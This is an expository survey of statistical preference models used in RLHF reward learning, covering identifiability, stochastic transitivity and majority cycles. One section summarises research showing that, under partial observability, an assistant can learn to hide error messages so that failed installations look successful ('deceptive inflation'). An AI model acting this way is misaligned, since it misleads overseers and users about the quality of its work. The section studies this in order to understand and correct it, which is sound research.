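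Under a KL penalty with a fixed β, doubling the scores changes the policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids this by limiting the policy's average divergence from the reference policy. The best policy has the same form as before, but β is now set so that the average divergence equals the limit. If all scores double, β doubles too, and the policy stays the same. This works only for a scale factor that all prompts share. If annotators are noisier on some prompts, the fitted score gaps are too small there, and the policy moves less on those prompts than it would with the true scores.

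If we also don't know the shape of the noise law, we can learn much less from a few responses. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60%, and A beats C 77.8%. If A's score is 1 and C's is 0, Bradley–Terry fits these win rates exactly and puts B at 0.32. If we assume only that a larger score gap gives a higher win rate, then B is closer to C than to A, and its score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Davidson and Marschak discuss the same situation with three options in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). They allow the middle option any value from 0 to 1, but their inequalities restrict it to the lower half of that range.

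Not every table of win rates has scores that fit, even with a free choice of noise law. The win rates must satisfy the quadruple condition, which applies to any four responses a, b, c and d:

if P(a ≻ b) ≥ P(c ≻ d), then P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ d).

This follows because a higher win rate means a larger score gap. The first inequality therefore means that r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d). Swapping r(b) and r(c) gives r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d), which is equivalent to the second inequality. For a finite set of responses, the condition is necessary but not always sufficient.

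Debreu proved a much stronger result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak describe it, the result uses two assumptions. The first is that if one option beats option *a* with probability below *q* and another beats it with probability above *q*, then some option beats it with probability exactly *q*. The second is that the win rate of *x* over *z* depends continuously on the win rates of *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*. Under these assumptions, the quadruple condition guarantees that scores exist, and the win rates determine them up to the choice of zero and unit.

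If A beats M exactly as often as M beats C, then M's score must be halfway between A's and C's, whatever the noise distribution. The midpoint between A and M is then three-quarters of the way from C to A, and repeating the process fills in the whole scale. A rich set of responses helps because a small set may not contain these midpoints.

The method also works only if people sometimes disagree. Davidson and Marschak point out that someone who always prefers six cents to five will also always prefer a large sum to nothing. Treating equal win rates as equal gaps would make an extra cent worth as much as the large sum.

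Kallus applies the same idea to language models but aims to learn the best policy instead of the scores. For three responses to one prompt, the gap between the first and third scores is the sum of the other two gaps. Suppose another set of scores explains the same choices with a different noise distribution. Its gaps must be an increasing function m of the true gaps, and they must add up in the same way. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for every pair of adjacent gaps u and v that occurs. If the gaps vary enough, only multiplication by a constant satisfies this equation, so only the scale is left undetermined.

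The variety of gaps can come from different prompts if the same noise law applies to all of them, so no single prompt needs Debreu's continuum of responses. But the proof requires prompts with at least three responses and comparisons among all three pairs. A finite dataset with two responses per prompt has no such triples, so a fitted model depends on assumptions about similar prompts. One of Kallus's three training methods fits an increasing curve from score gaps to choices together with the policy, whereas DPO fixes the logistic curve in advance.

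Response times also give information about the gaps. *Time will tell* (2018) considers models in which the win rate depends only on the difference in utility and the noise distribution is unknown. If people have compared both x and y with a third option z, their choices and response times together predict exactly how often x would beat y. If quicker answers reflect larger differences at the moment of choice, the spread of response times shows how those differences vary, whereas the choices show only how often they are positive.

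People also differ in how quickly they answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the model so that its score gaps follow that ranking. With simulated choices and response times, this method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons can't be grouped by annotator if they are anonymous.

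### Comparing sequences of actions

When an AI system carries out a task over many steps, an annotator compares two trajectories, each a sequence of situations and actions, but the developer may want a reward for every step. The usual model adds up the rewards along each trajectory to get its return, often giving later rewards less weight, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two returns. By the same argument as for scores, unlimited comparisons determine the returns of complete trajectories up to a single constant.

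Many reward functions can give the same returns. Suppose one function gives a delivery robot 10 for delivering a parcel. Another gives it 4 for picking the parcel up and 6 for delivering it, but subtracts the 4 if the robot loses the parcel or finishes while still holding it. Every complete trajectory has the same return under both, so comparisons can't distinguish them. The difference is also harmless, because the same behaviour is best under both. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds a value when the system enters a situation and subtracts it when the system leaves.

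*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible, and whether the remaining uncertainty would affect a given use. With logistic noise, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the rewards up to potential shaping of this kind, except for the rewards of steps the system can never reach. If annotators can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step.

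Annotators who make no mistakes can reveal less than those who do, because without noise, comparisons show only the order of the returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an annotator who never errs ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing. Logistic noise makes the two cases distinguishable in principle, because annotators would prefer winning to the safe outcome 99.998% of the time if the prize were 11 and 99.988% if it were 9. But telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Asking annotators to choose between the safe outcome and the gamble itself would show whether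 the risk is worth taking.

Rewards learned in one environment may also fail in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing only the expected reward of each action, the most that demonstrations can provide, can leave the rewards essentially unconstrained wherever an action has different effects in the new environment. Comparisons of trajectories contain more information, but none about steps that were impossible during training and become possible later.

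### What annotators judge in a sequence

All these results assume that annotators judge a trajectory by its return. Knox and colleagues question this assumption for short segments of behaviour. They compare a segment in which a car speeds towards a wall with one in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return (the total reward within the segment) because the crash has not happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones.

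"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the best policies, with or without noise. There is no such guarantee if people choose by partial return. For example, suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the system reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward would make each step worth +1, so the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. But when the two segments being compared have the same length, the addition raises both totals equally and no choice probability changes. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues for fragments, which allows comparisons between different lengths that would reveal the added constant.

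To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards in a simple delivery game and asked them to compare short routes. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return, with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.69. Regret also led to near-optimal policies more often when training data were scarce. With more data, both models gave near-optimal policies, though regret usually kept a small advantage. The participants knew the rewards and played on a small grid, so the experiment provides less evidence about tasks in which people can't recognise the best action.

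How people judge segments also depends on what the developer asks them to do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants towards one model or the other without changing the rewards. Showing participants each segment's partial return or regret moved their choices towards that quantity, as did training them to calculate it. In a different game after training, participants taught partial return still followed it more closely than untrained participants did, but those taught regret did not follow regret more closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings.

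These experiments matter less for ordinary chatbot training, which treats each response as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the preference models largely disappear in that case. The differences matter more when developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

An annotator may also judge a trajectory without seeing everything in it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. An annotator who sees no error message believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and so values it at 9. The annotator therefore also gives a 9 to a failed installation whose error was hidden, although it is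 worth 0. More comparisons from the same annotator would only give a more precise estimate of the 9.

Lang and colleagues model annotators as choosing by the return they expect, given what they have seen and what they believe about the rest. If what the annotator sees is fully determined by what happened, standard RLHF learns how good each trajectory looks to the annotator, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that when the resulting policy is worse than the true best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means the policy makes its performance look better than it is, for example by hiding errors. Overjustification means it sacrifices real performance to make a better impression.

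A developer who knew the annotator's beliefs could correct for some of this. The comparisons would then determine the annotator's expected return for each possible observation, again up to a constant, and the developer could work backwards from these to the true returns, sometimes recovering them completely. But if two trajectories always look the same and the annotator considers them equally likely, comparisons determine only the average of their returns. Adding 5 to one return and subtracting 5 from the other would change no choices, even if one trajectory is a success and the other a disaster.

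## Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

The score models so far make each win rate depend on the difference between two numbers. A developer can assume less by requiring only that the win rates within each triple of responses fit together. Let P12 be the win rate of y1 over y2, and define P23 and P13 in the same way. Whenever P12 and P23 are both at least 1/2, the conditions set a minimum for P13:

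- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P13 ≥ 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P13 ≥ min(P12, P23).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P13 ≥ max(P12, P23).

Each condition must hold for every triple of responses, in any order. If y1 beats y2 90% of the time and y2 beats y3 60% of the time, then y1 must beat y3 at least 50% of the time under weak transitivity, 60% under moderate and 90% under strong.

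### From Bradley–Terry to weak transitivity

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) orders the common models from most to least restrictive: Bradley–Terry, score-difference models with any noise distribution (which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* calls linear stochastic transitivity), then strong, moderate and weak transitivity. Each later class allows every table of win rates that the earlier classes allow, and the triples below show that it also allows some that they don't.

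| P12 | P23 | P13 | Most restrictive class that allows the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 | Bradley–Terry |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 | Score difference with another noise law |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Strong transitivity |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Moderate transitivity |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | Weak transitivity |

Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A beats C with probability 0.845. For that last probability to be 0.80, the noise distribution would have to give 0.7 for some score gap and 0.80 for twice that gap. Distributions that often produce extreme values do roughly this. Cauchy noise, for example, would give 0.81.

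If P13 is also 0.7, no strictly increasing noise law fits, because y1's lead over y3 is larger than its lead over y2. This example relies on exactly equal win rates. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) would still count it as a score-difference model, because it allows the noise law to have flat stretches.

They show with four cars that strong transitivity allows choices that score differences can't explain. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise choose mainly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of choices, car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, and car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5%. Car 2 always beats car 4, because it goes 12 kilometres further on a litre. These choices violate the quadruple condition from the previous section, because car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car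 4, but car 1 beats car 3 less often than car 2 beats car 4. The full table still satisfies strong transitivity, and we could adjust the numbers slightly to remove all the ties without removing the violation.

In the fourth triple, y1 does worse against y3 than against y2, even though most people prefer y2 to y3. This violates strong transitivity, but P13 = 0.7 is still above the smaller of the other two win rates, 0.6. In the last triple, P13 is below both of the other win rates, though a majority still prefers y1 to y3. If P13 fell below 1/2, there would be a majority cycle.

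### Rankings without scores

If no two responses tie exactly, weak transitivity means that there is a single ranking in which most people prefer each response to every response below it. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, describe this as the weakest assumption under which a global ranking exists, and give a way to estimate the ranking without assuming anything stronger. The ranking doesn't show how large the majorities are.

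The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that inconsistency alone cannot explain violations of weak transitivity. That is true of one person's choices, but in pooled data, violations can also come from differences between people who are each consistent (the Condorcet paradox).

Confirming weak transitivity takes more data than one might expect. The usual tests start from the assumption that it holds and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little evidence either way. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects this only if every triple is clearly far from a violation.

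Suppose the observed win rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55. The nearest violation of weak transitivity has P13 at 1/2. At that value, y3 would tie with y1, which beats y2, but y3 would still lose to y2. Toyoda's test needs about 420 comparisons of each pair to rule this out at the 5% level. It also needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, which RLHF datasets rarely provide. Toyoda leaves a similar test for strong transitivity to future work.

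### The scores behind strong transitivity

Strong transitivity has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret: if at least half of people prefer y to y', then y does at least as well as y' against every third response. This is close to assuming that each response has a score. In 1969 Tversky and Russo connected strong transitivity with simple scalability, which means that

P(y ≻ y' | x) = F( r(x, y), r(x, y') )

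for some score r and some function F that strictly increases in the first score and strictly decreases in the second. The win rate depends on the two scores, but it need not depend on their difference.

Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities*, shows that simple scalability is equivalent to a stricter form of strong transitivity, which adds the requirement that if P12 and P23 are both above 1/2, P13 must be strictly larger than both. If all three probabilities are 0.7, ordinary strong transitivity holds but the stricter form does not. For any finite or countable set of responses, Ryan proves that ordinary strong transitivity is equivalent to a looser score model, in which F may be flat in places but the response with the higher score must still win a majority.

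The order of these scores is meaningful, but the sizes of the gaps between them are not. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 reproduce the win rates, then so do scores of 1, 2 and 100 with a suitably adjusted F. The order is enough to pick the best of several samples, but not for RLHF with a KL penalty, which depends on the gaps.

### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose response A is a good answer and response A* is the same answer with a typo. People choose A over A* 98% of the time. Response B takes a completely different approach, and A beats it 53% of the time while A* beats it 51% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because it requires A to beat B at least 98% of the time, but moderate transitivity holds because it requires only 51%. In its equivalent form, strong transitivity requires A* to do at least as well as B against A, because a slight majority prefers A* to B. But A* beats A only 2% of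 the time, while B beats A 47% of the time.

This violation depends on where B ranks. If A beat B 51% of the time and B beat A* 51% of the time, A could beat A* 98% of the time without violating strong transitivity, although Bradley–Terry would predict about 52%. Comparing both versions with several unrelated responses is a better test, since some of those responses are likely to rank above or below both.

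The earlier example of Debreu's two buses has the same structure. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) discusses a 1958 version by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and several retellings. In one by L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the choice, but the child would immediately choose the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without it. In Tversky's version, the options are a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome.

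Experiments have found the same pattern. In 1969 Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates noticed a small difference in area more often when the rectangles had similar shapes. In other experiments cited by He and Natenzon, students chose between lotteries, and female túngara frogs chose between mating calls. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) adds an experiment on snacks. The table orders the options in each experiment so that y1 does at least as well as y2, and y2 at least as well as y3.

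| Options | P12 | P23 | P13 | Minimum under strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Lotteries | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Frog calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Snacks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

All four triples violate strong transitivity and satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review quoted by He and Natenzon found the same pattern in the wider literature, with frequent violations of strong transitivity but few of the weaker conditions. But Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study that rejected every noise distribution it tested and found that strong transitivity usually held. The difference probably depends in part on whether an experiment includes pairs of very similar options.

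AI systems can violate strong transitivity too, which matters when developers use them as annotators. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations for every combination of language model and dataset tested. In one example, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The paper presents such violations as evidence against all random utility models, in which people or systems choose the option with the higher noisy utility. That conclusion is too broad because random utility models with correlated noise can violate strong transitivity, as in the example of the buses. Strong transitivity does follow if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

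The near-duplicates would also defeat the payment scheme in *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024), which is designed to reward honest labelling. An annotator who reports preferring y to y' gains if a second annotator prefers a third response to y', and loses if another annotator prefers that third response to y. Under the strict form of strong transitivity, an honest annotator can expect to gain, because the third response should beat the worse of the two more often than the better one. But suppose an annotator prefers A* to B, and the third response is A. An honest report then has a 53% chance of a gain and a 98% chance of a loss, so the annotator would expect to earn more by claiming to prefer B.

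### Similarity or disagreement

He and Natenzon show that moderate transitivity corresponds to a model that allows for similarity:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = F( [r(x, y) − r(x, y')] / d(y, y') ).

Here F is strictly increasing and d is the distance between the two responses. The same score gap produces a more decisive win rate when the responses are closer together. Bakshi and colleagues' multipliers for related language models have the same effect. Their multiplier of 1.37 for two versions of one model corresponds to a distance of 0.73, if the distance between unrelated models is 1.

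The model produces moderate transitivity because d obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from y1 to y3 is at most the distance from y1 to y2 plus the distance from y2 to y3. The score gap between y1 and y3 is the sum of the other two gaps. Dividing that gap by the sum of the two distances gives a weighted average of the ratios for y1 and y2 and for y2 and y3, which can't be less than the smaller ratio. The actual ratio for y1 and y3 is at least as large as this average. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, using a slightly stricter definition in which P13 must exceed the smaller of the other two win rates unless all three are equal. Without the triangle inequality, the same formula can represent any table that satisfies weak transitivity.

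Comparisons of a finite set of responses can't identify r, d and F separately, but they do identify the order of the scores, and sometimes which of two distances is smaller. In the near-duplicate example, any model of this kind must place A closer to A* than to B.

However, d need not reflect how hard the responses are to compare. In the snack experiment, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Si gives a population that would produce exactly these numbers without anyone hesitating:

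| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

People disagree about whether chocolate or fruit is better, but most people on both sides prefer KitKat to M&M's. The preferences over the near-duplicate responses could come from a similar population, in which about half prefer A's approach, half prefer B's, and nearly everyone dislikes the typo. A violation of strong transitivity in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any individual violates it.

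Differences between people can't explain every violation of strong transitivity. If the same population judges all three pairs and every person's own choice probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, P13 can't be less than P12 + P23 − 1. When P12 is 0.9 and P23 is 0.8, the minimum is 0.7, so no mixture of such people could produce a P13 of 0.55. When P12 is 0.9 and P23 is 0.6, the minimum is 0.5, so the bound doesn't rule out a mixture if P13 is 0.7. In both the snack experiment and another on how similar images look, Si found that differences between people explained the data better than differences in difficulty. Two experiments aren't enough to show how often this is true of language model responses.

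### Learning about one pair from the others

The conditions also differ in how much a comparison of one pair reveals about other pairs. To study this, Shah and colleagues assume that annotators compare every pair of n responses once. One label gives very little information about a pair's win rate, so a good estimate has to combine labels from different pairs. They ask how small the average squared error across the table of win rates can be in the worst case.

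For Bradley–Terry and similar models with a known noise law, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under strong transitivity alone, the best estimator does almost as well, with an error of at most a constant times (log n)²/n. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the error stays above a fixed constant however large n becomes.

If we list the responses from best to worst, strong transitivity makes win rates monotone along every row and column of the table. For example, y1's win rate over y5 must lie between its win rates over y4 and y6. An estimator can therefore pool labels from neighbouring cells.

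Moderate transitivity can leave many cells unrelated to each other. The following example slightly adapts Shah and colleagues' proof to avoid exact ties. Ten responses are numbered from best to worst, and the better response wins 51% of the time in every pair except those where an odd-numbered response faces a worse, even-numbered one. In each of these 15 exceptions, out of 45 pairs, the better response can have any win rate from 51% to 100%, whatever the win rates in the others.

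Every response ranked between y1 and y6 has either an odd number, in which case y1 beats it 51% of the time, or an even number, in which case it beats y6 51% of the time. Either way, the smaller of the two win rates is 51%, so moderate transitivity requires only that y1 beat y6 at least 51% of the time. As n grows, about a quarter of all pairs remain this loosely constrained, and the only evidence about each pair is its single label.

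These are worst-case results. A developer can still estimate the win rate of any one pair by collecting many labels for it, whether or not any of the transitivity conditions holds. But for a pair with no labels, moderate transitivity provides only a lower bound on the win rate, which may be barely above one half.

The rates for strong transitivity and Bradley–Terry are nearly equal, but Bradley–Terry is easier to compute. Standard methods can fit it quickly, whereas Shah and colleagues' best estimator for strong transitivity may have to search through all possible orderings. A faster method they analyse has an error proportional to 1/√n. Still, if a table satisfies strong transitivity but no score-difference model fits it, as with the four cars, fitting such a model leaves an error that more data can't remove.

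Rastogi and colleagues find a similar divide in detecting whether two groups have different win rates. Assuming weak or moderate transitivity doesn't reduce the amount of data needed in the worst case. Using a test that makes no such assumption, they found that people's direct comparisons differ from those implied by their numerical ratings.

Moderate transitivity is more useful for finding a good response than for estimating the whole table. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) considers a developer who can choose each comparison based on earlier results. Finding a response close to the best of n takes a number of comparisons proportional to n² under weak transitivity, but only to n under moderate transitivity. Under weak transitivity, a response can nearly tie with almost every other response and still lose badly to one, and only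 a direct comparison between those two would reveal this.

Ranking all the responses is harder. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) shows that it takes on the order of n² comparisons, even under strong transitivity. The number falls to the order of n log n if the win rates also satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality, which requires that P13 − ½ be at most (P12 − ½) + (P23 − ½).

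## Majority cycles among people with consistent preferences

All three transitivity conditions rule out majority cycles, but a population can have one even if every person in it ranks the responses consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the standard example, in which three equal groups rank three responses:

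| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| One third | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| One third | y3 | y1 | y2 |

Two of the three groups prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1, so each of these win rates is two thirds. This could happen if the first group judged by accuracy, the second by brevity and the third by warmth. Whichever response an assistant gives, two thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative.

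The three win rates in such a cycle can average at most two thirds. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, because agreeing with all three would make the ranking circular, so the win rates add up to at most 2. If each response beat the next one 70% of the time, the data could not come from a single population of people who each answer by a ranking. For a cycle of four responses, the highest possible average is three quarters.

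If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. The scores would be the same if every annotator were indifferent among the responses. If annotators compare y1 with y2 twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores rank y1 first, y3 second and y2 last, although nobody's preferences have changed. In both cases, more data would only make the score estimates more precise.

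### Cycles within one person

One person's repeated choices can also form a majority cycle. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each on 20 of 30 occasions. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day.

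A win rate of two thirds around a cycle therefore has at least three possible explanations. People may have different fixed rankings, as in Condorcet's example. Each person may have a ranking that changes from one occasion to the next, as the adviser's does. Or each person may prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, but choose the opposite by mistake a third of the time. If each annotator gives one anonymous label, all three populations produce the same data.

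A developer could learn more by asking each annotator about all three pairs in one sitting. People with fixed rankings would never give cyclic answers. People with cyclic preferences who made independent mistakes a third of the time would give cyclic answers a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). The single sitting matters because if the student asked his adviser the three questions on three randomly chosen days, her answers would also form a cycle a third of the time.

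### When scores can match every majority

To get the direction of every majority right, a reward model must score y above y' whenever most people prefer y to y', but it need not predict the size of the majority. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle.

If such a score r exists, there can be no cycle, since a cycle would require r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1). Conversely, suppose there are finitely many responses and no cycle. Some response must then beat all the others, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until we came back to one we had already visited. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

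The result concerns only the order of the scores. As earlier examples showed, the Bradley–Terry model can fail to reproduce win rates even when they contain no cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues also show that if a cycle exists, so does a cycle of three responses. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1. If y3 beats y1, then y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle. If y1 beats y3, then y1, y3 and y4 form a cycle. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, so checking every triple is enough to detect any cycle, and ten responses have 120 triples.

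This shortcut fails if there are exact ties. Suppose four equal groups have the rankings y1 y2 y3 y4, y2 y3 y4 y1, y3 y4 y1 y2 and y4 y1 y2 y3. Each response beats the next 75% of the time, but y1 ties with y3 and y2 ties with y4, so no three responses form a cycle.

A cycle also need not include the best response. Liu, Long and colleagues give a table in which y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, but a fourth response is preferred to each of them 51% to 53% of the time. This makes the fourth response a Condorcet winner, one that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. No scores can match all the majorities in this table, but a developer who only wants the Condorcet winner can ignore the cycle.

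### How often cycles should be expected

With three responses there are six possible rankings, and the share of people who hold each one determines whether there is a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues drew these shares at random, treating every combination as equally likely, and found that about 6% produced a cycle. Real populations are not random draws, so the proportion with cycles may differ. People who read the same two answers often agree about which is better, and one ranking held by more than half of people is enough to prevent a cycle.

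For larger numbers of responses, they consider a panel of m labellers, each of whom draws a complete ranking of n responses at random. In their first theorem, all rankings are equally likely. If there are at least three labellers, the probability that the panel's majorities contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

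We can see why with three labellers. Their rankings of any three responses have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations, of which 12 produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is therefore 1/18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate triples, the order within each triple is independent of the order within the others, so the probability that none is cyclic is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The 300 responses also contain more than four million other triples, any of which could be cyclic.

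The second theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each labeller draws a ranking from a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles still become nearly certain as n grows, provided all the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers.

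They conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. That depends on treating the panel as the population.

### A panel and the population behind it

The second theorem fixes the number of labellers and lets the number of responses grow. Its constants depend on m, A and B, so it does not settle what happens when the number of labellers grows and the responses stay the same.

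In a very large population that follows one Luce model, the share of people who rank y1 above y2 equals the probability that a single draw does so. With three responses, a draw can put y1 above y2 in two ways. Either y1 comes first, or y3 comes first and y1 comes next:

λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) + λ₃/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) · λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂).

The weight of y3 cancels out. The same happens with any number of responses, because picking other responses first does not change the odds between y1 and y2. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each response's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. If the weights are all different, a majority prefers the higher-weighted response in every pair, so there can be no cycle. The response with the highest weight is the Condorcet winner.

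For example, let the weights be 2.25, 1.5 and 1. In the whole population, y1 beats y2 60% of the time, y2 beats y3 60% of the time, and y1 beats y3 69% of the time. A panel of three people drawn from this population has about a 4.2% chance of producing a majority cycle. For a panel of 1,001 people, the chance is less than one in a billion.

Adding enough responses makes a cycle nearly certain for any fixed panel, while a cycle becomes nearly impossible if the responses are fixed, have different weights, and are judged by enough labellers. These results are compatible because the weights must lie between A and B. As responses are added, more of them are almost equally good, and a small panel will often get the order of near-equals wrong.

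The constants in the first theorem, by contrast, do not depend on the number of labellers. If all rankings are equally likely, cycles remain common however large the panel is. In that case, however, every win rate in the population is exactly 50%, so the panel's majorities come from chance. With 10,001 labellers, an observed win rate typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point.

The same distinction applies to Liu, Long and colleagues' result on Condorcet winners. For a panel of three under either model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but the large Luce population always has one if its weights are all different.

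Whether a panel's cycle matters therefore depends on whose preferences the developer wants to represent. A committee of five people who will use the system themselves may have a real cycle. If the five are a sample from millions of users who follow one Luce model, the cycle is sampling error, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to more people would correct it. The theorems do not show that large populations usually have cycles, but a large population can have one if different groups follow different models, as Condorcet's three groups do.

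### Single-peaked preferences

People can also disagree widely without producing a cycle if they all see the responses as lying along the same line. Suppose three responses differ only in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they exclude majority cycles.

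If one response is short, one medium and one long, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the medium one last. So anyone who prefers short to medium must rank them short, medium, long. If these people are a majority, their ranking decides all three comparisons and there is no cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers long to medium. If neither group is a majority and there are no ties, the medium response beats both of the others. Because any cycle implies a cycle of three, the argument extends to any number of responses on the line. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, each response is some group's last choice.

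People can disagree about which length is best without creating a majority cycle, as long as their rankings are all single-peaked along the same line from short to long. But even a few exceptions can create one. Suppose 49% of people rank the responses short, medium, long, and another 49% rank them medium, long, short. Both rankings are single-peaked. The remaining 2% rank them long, short, medium, which is not single-peaked, perhaps because they want either a full explanation or a one-line answer. Short then beats medium with 51%, medium beats long with 98%, and long beats short with 51%, which completes the cycle.

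Single-peakedness is most plausible when a developer varies one feature, such as length or formality, and holds everything else fixed. Samples from a language model usually differ in several ways, and people who care about different features need not place them along the same line.

### Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

These results assume that each person has a consistent ranking. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments with gambles. The main one used five gambles, ordered so that each had a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Someone who ignored small differences in probability would pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but might prefer the better odds when comparing the first and last. Each participant chose between every pair 20 times, with other questions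 in between. Tversky reported that some participants systematically violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person whose ranking varies can, like the adviser, violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. They therefore test whether the choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, using the bound from the previous section, that P13 can't be less than P12 + P23 − 1. They call this the triangle inequality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, which used the same test on people with brain damage, states that for up to five options these inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they hold for every triple, in every order, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities.

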